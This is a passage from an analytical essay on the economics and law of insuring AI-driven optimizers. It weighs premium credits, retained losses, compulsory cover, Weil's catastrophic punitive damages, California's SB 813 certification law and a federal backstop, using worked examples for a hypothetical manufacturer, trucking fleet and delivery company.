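The RIMS industrial group doesn't include chemical makers, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for them. In the pricing example, each hypothetical plant paid $200,000 for $50 million of cover. If such a plant costs $100 million a year to run, refunding the whole premium would offset an efficiency loss of 0.2%. Halving the chance of an explosion cut the premium by $25,000, enough to offset a loss of 0.025%.

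Outside trucking, then, an ordinary credit covers very little lost efficiency. A retailer whose stock optimizer gave up 0.1% of efficiency to keep aisles clear of pallets would lose five times what a 15% credit could return. It would come out ahead only if the clearer aisles cut its injury costs by more than 80%.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It splits the fleet's $30 million into $13.7 million of premium and $16.3 million of retained losses and legal costs, the proportions ATRI reports for the largest fleets.

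| Change | Manufacturer's yearly gain or loss | Fleet's yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.95 million | +$0.50 million |
| The setting costs 0.25% instead of 0.5% | −$0.95 million | +$2.50 million |
| The insurer gives no credit | −$3.70 million | −$1.56 million |
| The credit is 25% | −$2.45 million | +$1.87 million |
| Retained losses fall by twice as much | −$2.65 million | +$2.94 million |
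| Premium and retained losses are twice as large | −$1.90 million | +$5.00 million |

For the manufacturer, the efficiency loss matters far more than the credit, because the loss applies to $800 million of costs and the credit to $5 million of premium. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the forecast loss changes the result by $800,000, which is more than the entire credit. A manufacturer should therefore do a careful back-test before negotiating with insurers. No single change in the table is enough for the savings to cover the setting's cost. Even if that cost were halved, the credit were 25% and retained losses fell by 20%, all at once, the manufacturer would be $150,000 short.

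Whether the savings cover the fleet's efficiency loss depends on the insurer. If crashes fall by 15% but the premium stays the same, the fleet saves only $2.4 million. To break even, it needs a premium credit of at least 11%. The credits in earlier sections ran from the 5% that FM gave for climate protection to 20% for anaesthetists, and many states cap an underwriter's discretionary adjustment at 25%, so 11% is possible. An underwriter would still have to accept that a software setting justifies as large a credit as a sprinkler system or a patient monitor.

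### When safer driving doesn't lower the bill

American trucking companies have already achieved something close to the invented fleet's 15%. ATRI reports that crashes causing injuries were 15.3% less frequent in 2024 than in 2019. But between 2021 and 2024, liability premiums rose 18.6% per mile while crash rates fell 2.6%, according to ATRI (2026), because the cost of each claim was rising. ATRI also notes that commercial auto insurers lost money in all but one of the last ten years, so they had little profit to give back as discounts.

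The insurers may still have taken safety into account, since premiums would probably have risen further if crashes had become more common. But the general rise in premiums makes a credit hard to see. A fleet that earned a 15% credit over those three years would have ended up paying almost exactly what it paid at the start, and its accountants might have concluded that caution had saved nothing. The right comparison is with the premium the fleet would have paid that year on the aggressive setting, which it can learn only by asking the insurer to quote for both settings.

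Retained losses respond more directly. ATRI linked six safety technologies, including automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection, to lower liability losses per mile. Lockridge (2026), in *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?*, notes that forward collision warning had the strongest link. These are only correlations, and fleets that buy such equipment may also hire and train more carefully.

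A fleet also buys its cover in layers, often from different insurers, and has to negotiate a credit on each. *High deductibles vs. low coverage* (Cannon, 2026) reports that cover between $5 million and $20 million cost about 3.4 cents a mile in 2024. A discount from the insurer of the first $5 million doesn't reduce that cost. The upper layers pay for the rare, enormous verdicts that a conservative setting is partly meant to prevent, so the insurers selling them have the most to gain from it, but they tend to know the least about how the fleet runs its dispatch system.

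### Why a condition can outweigh a discount

The formula's last term, p × V, can be larger than everything else in it. Suppose the manufacturer's biggest customers bring in $40 million of profit a year and require their suppliers to carry liability insurance. If the aggressive setting creates a 10% chance each year that insurers will refuse to renew, the manufacturer's expected loss is $4 million a year, which alone matches the cost of the conservative setting. At 15%, the expected loss is $6 million, more than the insurer could offer by refunding the entire premium.

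American law requires interstate trucking companies to carry liability insurance, at least $750,000 for ordinary freight, so a fleet that no insurer will cover has to stop operating unless regulators let it insure itself.

Making the conservative setting a condition of coverage is also easier for the insurer than offering a discount for it. To set a fair discount, the insurer has to estimate how much the setting lowers its claims. It can require the setting without that estimate if it believes the requirement is worthwhile, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. A 15% credit costs the manufacturer's insurer $750,000 a year, while a condition costs it nothing unless the manufacturer leaves.

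The manufacturer can switch insurers, though, which weakens the condition. If a rival insurer will cover the aggressive setting for a 10% higher premium, refusing the condition costs the manufacturer $500,000 a year instead of $40 million. Conditions are strongest when cover is scarce. A third of the fleets ATRI surveyed had to buy more layers of insurance just to keep the limit they held in 2021, and such fleets can't easily turn down an insurer's terms. But in 2008, businesses' cost of risk fell by 9.4% relative to revenue, largely because premiums fell in almost every line of business, according to Insurance Journal (2009). A firm that disliked a condition that year could probably have found an insurer that didn't impose one.

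A condition doesn't repay the firm either. The manufacturer that accepts it still spends $4 million a year on caution, and only avoids something worse. If every insurer imposed the same condition, caution might cost less, at least for firms like the delivery company, whose customers couldn't switch to a faster rival if the rival's insurer also required 20-minute deadlines.

### One-year policies and lasting investments

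Liability policies usually last a year, which suits a setting the firm can change at will much better than it suits a lasting investment. The firm bears the efficiency loss from a conservative setting and receives the credit in the same year, and it can return to the aggressive setting if the credit disappears.

Suppose the manufacturer could spend $6 million on a separate shutdown system and a verified filter, which would let its optimizer run at nearly full efficiency. If these safeguards saved the same $1.05 million a year, they would save $10.5 million over ten years, before interest, so the investment looks sound.

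But $7.5 million of that total is premium credit, and the insurer has promised only the first year of it. A new underwriter may not value the filter, or the insurer may stop covering chemical plants. If there is a 30% chance at each renewal that the credit ends for good, the expected credits over ten years fall from $7.5 million to about $2.4 million. With the $3 million saved on retained losses, the total is $5.4 million, and the investment no longer pays for itself, although the shutdown system is as safe as before.

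Insurers have good reasons not to fix a price for ten years. The premium for trucking cover between $10 million and $15 million rose by 45% from 2021 to 2024, so an insurer that had guaranteed the 2021 price would have ended up charging far too little. An insurer could instead promise the manufacturer 15% off the going rate for as long as the shutdown system passed its yearly test.

The insurer could still lose its safer customer to a cheaper rival at any renewal, a problem Abraham and Schwarcz raise. A five-year contract binding both sides would prevent this, but the firm couldn't shop around if premiums fell.

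### Deductibles and self-insurance

A firm that pays its own claims keeps the savings from a conservative setting without having to persuade anyone that the setting works. The delivery company's 20-minute deadline avoided an estimated 35 cents of injury payments per delivery, at a cost of 10 cents. If the company paid every claim itself, it would keep all 35 cents, but with a small deductible and a flat premium, nearly all of that saving would go to its insurer.

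Many large fleets come close to that. According to Cannon, every surveyed fleet with 501 to 1,000 trucks insured its own first layer of losses. The invented fleet bears a little over half of its crash costs, so it still needs a credit from its insurer. Without one, it would have to bear about 89% of its crash costs for a 15% fall to cover the $4 million.

ATRI found that fleets retaining more risk in their first layer had lower combined premiums and liability losses. In the year after fleets cut their total cover, those combined costs fell by 2.4%, while they rose by 4.8% for fleets that kept the same cover and by 6.1% for fleets that increased it. These figures overstate the benefit of carrying more risk, because safe, wealthy fleets are more likely to choose high deductibles, and because a fleet that buys less cover saves on premiums immediately, while a verdict above its new limit may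 not come for twenty years.

Retained losses can also exceed the deductible. In 2018, a Texas jury returned a verdict against Werner Enterprises over a fatal crash, and the company's policies left it responsible for the first $10 million, plus interest. Werner's *Commitments and Contingencies* reports that the company had recognized a liability of $45.7 million for the case, including interest, by June 2025, when the Texas Supreme Court reversed the verdict. A firm that estimates R from its deductible alone can miss most of a loss like this.

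Small firms have the opposite difficulty. In ATRI's figures, fleets with 5 to 25 trucks had unusually low out-of-pocket costs in 2025 because so few of them had a crash. A small fleet that used last year's losses as R would conclude that it had almost nothing to save. It needs an average over many years, or figures from similar fleets.

Some smaller fleets join a group captive, an insurer that its members own together. The captive pools their first layer of losses and buys reinsurance against the largest ones. As with the mill owners' refund, a member that prevented a loss would share the saving with all the others, so the slower setting would make financial sense only if the captive charged each member by its own loss record.

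Losses above the policy limit also belong in R, and firms appear to be taking on more of them. Chubb (2024), an insurer that sells high-limit cover, reports that the median liability limit in health care was nearly 32% below its 2014 level, or almost half after inflation. A hospital with a lower limit has more reason to keep a scheduling optimizer from overloading its night staff, but only up to the point where it could not pay the damages.

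Part of a large firm's premium may pay for services. Trout notes that large firms could often bear their own losses but still buy insurance because insurers are good at handling claims and preventing accidents. A safer setting doesn't make those services much cheaper, so if a firm's accidents fall by 15%, its premium will usually fall by less.

### Counting each saving once

The easiest mistake is to count an insured claim twice. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers calculate that the conservative setting prevents $1 million a year of claims that the insurer would have paid, and the insurer gives the manufacturer a $750,000 credit for it. The manufacturer has saved $750,000, not $1.75 million, because the $1 million is the insurer's saving and the credit is the manufacturer's share of it.

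Experience rating can cause the same error more slowly. After a few years with fewer accidents, the manufacturer's own record lowers its premium, and the insurer may withdraw the credit because the record already reflects the safer setting. The manufacturer should count the whole difference between the two premiums once, however the insurer labels it.

An insurer may offer a credit for the conservative setting and also make that setting a condition of coverage. If the insurer is certain to refuse to cover the aggressive setting, there is no premium for that setting to discount. The firm should then count what it would lose without the insurer's coverage and leave out the credit.

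In published accounts, a trucking company's "insurance and claims" expense normally includes both its premiums and the losses it pays itself, so anyone who treats that expense as the premium and then adds deductibles will count the deductibles twice. ATRI's three categories are easier to use because they separate premiums, retained losses and litigation.

Most of the indirect costs of injuries should probably not be added to the savings. They include overtime and idle machines, which a back-test that compares the full operating costs of the two settings has already counted in E. Even adding all of them would leave the total well below $4 million. In Leader's Edge (2016), a magazine for insurance brokers, an industry executive says that a workplace injury with $20,000 in direct costs really costs close to $100,000, because indirect costs are two to four times as large. Applied to the manufacturer's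 $300,000 saving on retained losses, the highest multiple would add $1.2 million and bring the total to $2.25 million.

A firm can also credit its optimizer with savings that had another cause. Werner Enterprises' insurance and claims expense fell 20%, from $145 million in 2024 to $116 million in 2025, but only because the company reversed $45.7 million when it won in the Texas Supreme Court. Without the reversal, the expense would have risen by more than 11%. A safety programme that began in 2025 could have been wrongly credited with the fall.

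## Changing the rules where the savings are too small

For the invented manufacturer, savings on premiums and retained losses covered only about a quarter of the cost of a conservative setting. The savings can be even smaller for a firm that could never pay for the harm its optimizer might cause. Lawmakers and courts could increase the savings by requiring firms to buy insurance, raising some damages awards, or giving legal protection to firms whose systems pass an audit.

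### Firms with too little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, analyses firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a small chemical firm has $2 million of assets. On the aggressive setting, its reactor optimizer has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing an explosion that does $50 million of damage to the neighbours. The conservative setting is worth its cost because it halves that chance, preventing $125,000 a year of expected harm for $40,000 a year in lost output.

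The owners can lose at most $2 million, so the conservative setting is worth only $5,000 a year to them, and they choose the aggressive one. They also won't buy full insurance voluntarily, because it would cost at least $250,000 a year to protect them from an expected loss of $10,000.

If the law makes the firm buy $50 million of cover, the result depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

| Firm's position | Yearly saving from the conservative setting | Setting it chooses |
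|---|---|---|
| Could pay the full $50 million itself | $125,000 | Conservative |
| Has $2 million and no insurance | $5,000 | Aggressive |
| Must insure, and the premium follows the setting | $125,000 | Conservative |
| Must insure, at the same premium for both settings | $0 | Aggressive |

A flat premium gives a firm less incentive to take precautions than no insurance would. An uninsured firm would pay $3,000 for a precaution that halved the risk, but an insured firm would pay nothing for it. The premium doesn't have to match the risk exactly, though. The conservative setting is worth its cost to the firm as long as the insurer passes on at least about a third of the reduction in expected claims.

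Trout notes, however, that in later theory a firm close to insolvency may spend freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This effect weakens as accidents become rarer, so it would do little to protect the chemical firm's neighbours.

### What happened when firms had to show they could pay

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) is some of the best evidence that judgment-proof firms behave this way. Small oil and gas producers in Texas could leave a well unplugged, go bankrupt and let the state pay for the clean-up. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring every producer to post a bond, typically between $25,000 and $250,000 depending on how many wells it had. The rule took effect for each producer at its next yearly licence renewal, so Boomhower could compare producers already covered with those not yet covered.

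About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, and these tended to have worse environmental records. Larger firms with better records took over most of the wells. Producers abandoned roughly 70% fewer wells, and violations of the rules protecting water fell by about a quarter. Some of this improvement came from replacing careless firms, so a similar rule for optimizers might remove the worst users without making the remaining ones more cautious.

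Yin, Kunreuther and White's study of underground fuel tanks helps separate the effect of compulsory cover from the effect of its price. It found more than 20% fewer leaks after Michigan closed its public clean-up fund, based on 14 years of records on individual sites and a comparison with neighbouring states that kept their funds. Federal rules already required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, and membership of the state fund had satisfied those rules. Closing the fund therefore kept this requirement but tied the price of cover to each tank's risk. Michigan's owners closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked, which suggests that the risk-based price mattered more than the requirement to be covered.

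Both studies concern equipment that an inspector can count and date, unlike an optimizer's setting.

### Whom the proposals would reach

Much of the writing on AI insurance is about frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Some of the proposals would not affect a firm that plans deliveries or runs a reactor.

| Proposal | Ordinary firm running an optimizer | Frontier AI developer |
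|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | Yes, and some vehicle laws already require it | Yes, under a new law |
| Mutual or joint pool for AI catastrophes | No | Yes |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | Only if its worst accident would be too large to insure | Yes |
| Legal protection for certified systems | Yes | Yes |
| Government backstop | Indirectly, through the price of cover | Yes |

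### Compulsory insurance

A law could require any firm that lets an optimizer control vehicles or dangerous machinery to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. If the delivery company were fully insured, its 20-minute deadline would pay for itself once the premium fell by about 29% of the 35 cents per delivery that the deadline saves in injury payments.

The strongest objection is that compulsory insurance can make people less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American traffic deaths from 1970 to 1998, when many states made drivers buy liability insurance, and concluded that more insurance led to more deaths. Trout also cites research suggesting that pollution insurance sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution and at best reduced it slightly.

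Supporters can reply that the results depend on the price, as they did in Michigan. Car insurers in those years knew little about how their customers drove, whereas a dispatch log records every deadline. This reply works only if the insurer reads the log, and a law requiring insurance doesn't make it do that.

Trout himself warns against a broad mandate. If many developers and deployers had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, he expects insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and learn about the risks only as claims came in. With so many small customers, they would have little reason to study each one. He also expects the largest companies would meet the requirement through pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no outsider would check them.

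A mandate limited to activities that insurers already understand, such as commercial driving, would avoid some of this. But legal minimums tend to go out of date. The $750,000 minimum for interstate trucking has not changed since the 1980s and would be more than $2 million if it had kept up with inflation.

### A mutual for AI catastrophes

Trout prefers an insurance mandate for frontier developers alone. They would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or help with making biological weapons. Insurers couldn't exclude those catastrophes, and developers couldn't use pure captives to meet the requirement.

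No insurer is likely to sell that much cover on its own, so Trout wants the developers to form a mutual. Its engineers would assess each member's systems, as nuclear insurers assess plants, and the mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers sell the cover through a joint pool, probably at a higher price. In Trout's account, the threat of the pool would encourage developers to choose the mutual.

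As with the reactor owners' shared fund, members would have a reason to watch one another, but the one at fault would pay only its share. With five developers, an equal share of a $2 billion disaster would be $400 million, though the mutual could charge riskier members more.

The nuclear industry is Trout's main precedent, but American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and lost no customers by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers study their systems. They might also use the mutual to keep out newcomers. Trout answers that American law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a member. The ban does less to protect members' trade secrets.

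Another objection is that a $2 billion limit is small beside the disasters Trout has in mind. He replies that once a potential loss is large enough, making it larger probably won't lead a developer and its insurer to do much more to prevent it, so a high limit needn't match the worst case. That is plausible when the choice is whether to test, but less so when a precaution costs billions.

The mutual insurer would not help the delivery company. Pooling could still help in an ordinary industry if, for example, hundreds of chemical plants owned an insurer that specialized in reactor optimizers and based each plant's premium on its own record.

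### Punitive damages as a price on larger disasters

Some disasters would cause damages too large for any court to collect or any insurer to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging for that risk in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large to compensate. The injured person wouldn't have to prove malice or recklessness.

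The award would follow from a short formula:

punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × unpayable loss) / chance of a warning case

Suppose an AI agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage beyond what its developer could pay, which is an expected unpayable loss of $10 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing a $5 million accident, which serves as the warning case. The court would add $200 million to the $5 million, so the developer would pay an average of $10 million a year for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. A more conservative setting that halved the chance of catastrophe would save the developer $5 million a year, if the court could recognize that the risk was lower.

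A court would have to estimate a probability such as 1 in 10,000 for something that has never happened, and an error of a factor of ten would change the award by a factor of ten. Supporters can reply that developers in effect pay nothing for this risk under present law, and that a regulator would need the same estimate. Still, a developer might respond by fixing the visible failures that are cheap to fix and lead to lawsuits, while leaving the catastrophic weakness alone. The court would then have no case about a smaller harm in which to charge for the catastrophic risk.

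American constitutional law is another obstacle. The award in the example is 40 times the compensation, well above the nine-to-one ratio that the Supreme Court has treated as a rough limit since *State Farm*. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's conduct could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's award would charge for a risk to millions of such people.

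The proposal could apply to a chemical plant if a gas release might injure a whole town. It would rarely apply to the delivery company, because insurers can cover even its worst crashes. If the company were judgment-proof, a larger award would change little, because it couldn't pay the smaller one.

### Legal protection for certified systems

Lawmakers could also reduce a firm's liability when an approved auditor has certified its AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have given firms a complete defence if their system was certified when the injury occurred, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The committee objected that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves victims to bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, considered itself qualified to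 become a certifier.

Legislators weakened the bill several times. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and later removed the presumption too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the next version, in which a state commission would have written minimum and advanced safety standards. Amendments in August 2026 removed the commission and its standards, and BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the change.

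Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. Firms don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a certified firm can show the audit to a jury and still lose. Accounts that describe SB 813 as a safe harbour, including CSIS's, refer to earlier versions.

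The definition of AI is broad enough that a dispatch optimizer probably qualifies, and the clause about lawsuits covers firms that use AI as well as those that build it. We can estimate the effect on the delivery company's choice from its expected injury payments per million deliveries, which were $500,000 at 12 minutes and $150,000 at 20 minutes. The slower deadline cost $100,000.

- If certification were a complete defence and an auditor would certify either deadline, the company would pay nothing to victims at 12 minutes. The slower deadline would save nothing and still cost $100,000.
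- If certification were a complete defence and auditors insisted on 20 minutes, the slower deadline would save $500,000.
- Under SB 813 as signed, suppose a good audit lowered the share of injuries at 20 minutes that lead to payment from 30% to 25%. It would save another $25,000, from which the company would have to pay the auditor.

A strong legal defence can therefore either remove the reason for caution or save the company several times what caution costs, depending on what the certifier demands. SB 813 offers little protection, so it avoids removing that reason. An audit that criticized the 12-minute deadline could hurt the company in court, just as its own memos could.

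Other states have gone further. CSIS reports that Connecticut will license up to five verification organizations in a pilot starting in July 2027, and that verification will carry a defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits. An Ohio bill that was still in committee in August 2026 would create a presumption against liability for verified systems. An injured person could overcome it only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the verifier, or hiding risks discovered later. If the verifier failed to notice a dangerous deadline, the pedestrian would probably recover nothing.

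Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for a lenient one, as issuers of securities shopped among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS, whose report Fathom funded, replies that states would license the verifiers and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules address the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a verifier that refuses to pass too many clients may still lose business. California's law forbids fees that depend on the result but allows the audited company to pay the market rate, so that problem remains.

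CSIS's stronger point is that an insurer relying on a verification would still have its own money at risk. The protection would work better if a firm received it only while an independent insurer also covered the system, because the insurer would lose money when a lenient verifier was wrong.

### A government backstop

If thousands of firms use the same AI model, a single failure could cause more claims than insurers can pay. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop with three layers. Insurers or developers would pay the first losses, an industry fund would pay the next, and the government would pay only for losses beyond both. CSIS cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. The proposal is based on the nuclear industry's arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act.

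A government backstop mainly makes insurance cheaper. If the government paid all losses above $1 billion without charging for it, the yearly premium for each of the 100 chemical plants sharing one optimizer would fall from $5.15 million to about $1.11 million, so far more plants could afford cover.

The insurer would also gain less from a safer setting. Halving the chance of failure used to cut its expected claims by $25,000 per plant, but would now cut them by only $5,000, because taxpayers would get the rest of the saving. Making the cover cheaper in this way therefore shrinks the discount an insurer can fund from a careful plant's lower claims.

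CSIS acknowledges this problem, reporting a warning that the federal terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002, works in practice as a subsidy and may have weakened insurers' efforts to prevent losses. It proposes that the industry's own money cover losses before the government's does, which keeps some of the incentive to prevent them. A fee that rose with each plant's risk would keep more of that incentive, but the government would then have to judge optimizer settings itself.

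The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that a backstop is needed. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. This overlooks that a firm expecting a rescue may take more risk long before it needs one.

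Congress would also have to define the event that triggers payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug maker Merck and its insurers disputed whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in claims, and they did not settle until January 2024. A backstop that paid for "AI catastrophes" without defining them could cause similar disputes over whether AI caused an explosion.

### What the critics would do instead

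Every proposal that depends on insurers assumes that they can recognize a safer system. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt this for most AI, citing the poor results of cyber insurance. They note that outsiders often can't see harms such as a chatbot giving wrong advice or an agent transferring money incorrectly, and that these harms may never be recorded. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, so an insurer may demand the wrong ones.

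Trout replies that crude prices still help, because a premium that rises with the scale of a developer's business will discourage it from expanding too fast, even if the insurer can't judge its precautions. But Trout in effect concedes the critics' main point about a firm choosing how hard to run its optimizer, because a premium based only on scale is the same at 12 minutes as at 20.

Some critics also worry that private rules will crowd out public ones, because if insurers write and enforce the standards, the government may never build the expertise to do so. Trout accepts that this fear is reasonable, but answers that insurers sometimes test a safeguard and then press governments to require it, as car insurers did with airbags, and that the threat of regulation makes private rules work better. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, raises a related concern in Tech Policy Press.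 He warns that a lack of European rules could hurt small firms that use AI, because they may be unable to afford cover if insurers take the lead.

For a known danger, a public rule can be simpler. China could make its recommended speed of 15 kilometres per hour binding without an insurer's estimate of accident rates. The limit would then apply to every platform, so a careful company would not lose customers to a faster rival. Such a rule is harder to write for reactors, because the safe temperature differs from plant to plant.

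Schwarcz and Wolff would start by requiring companies to report incidents, which would help both regulators and insurers. They argue that the United States could have begun collecting mandatory reports on cyberattacks 20 years earlier if it had not expected insurers to gather the data. CSIS agrees that data is needed and suggests adding a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year in return for limited protection from penalties.

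For optimizers, each report would need to include the setting in force at the time, and the firm would have to report its total activity under each setting. By sharing their records, forty companies that each make 50,000 deliveries a week could learn in about a year, instead of more than 35, whether a 20-minute deadline halves serious injuries. Their insurers could then base a discount on the result.
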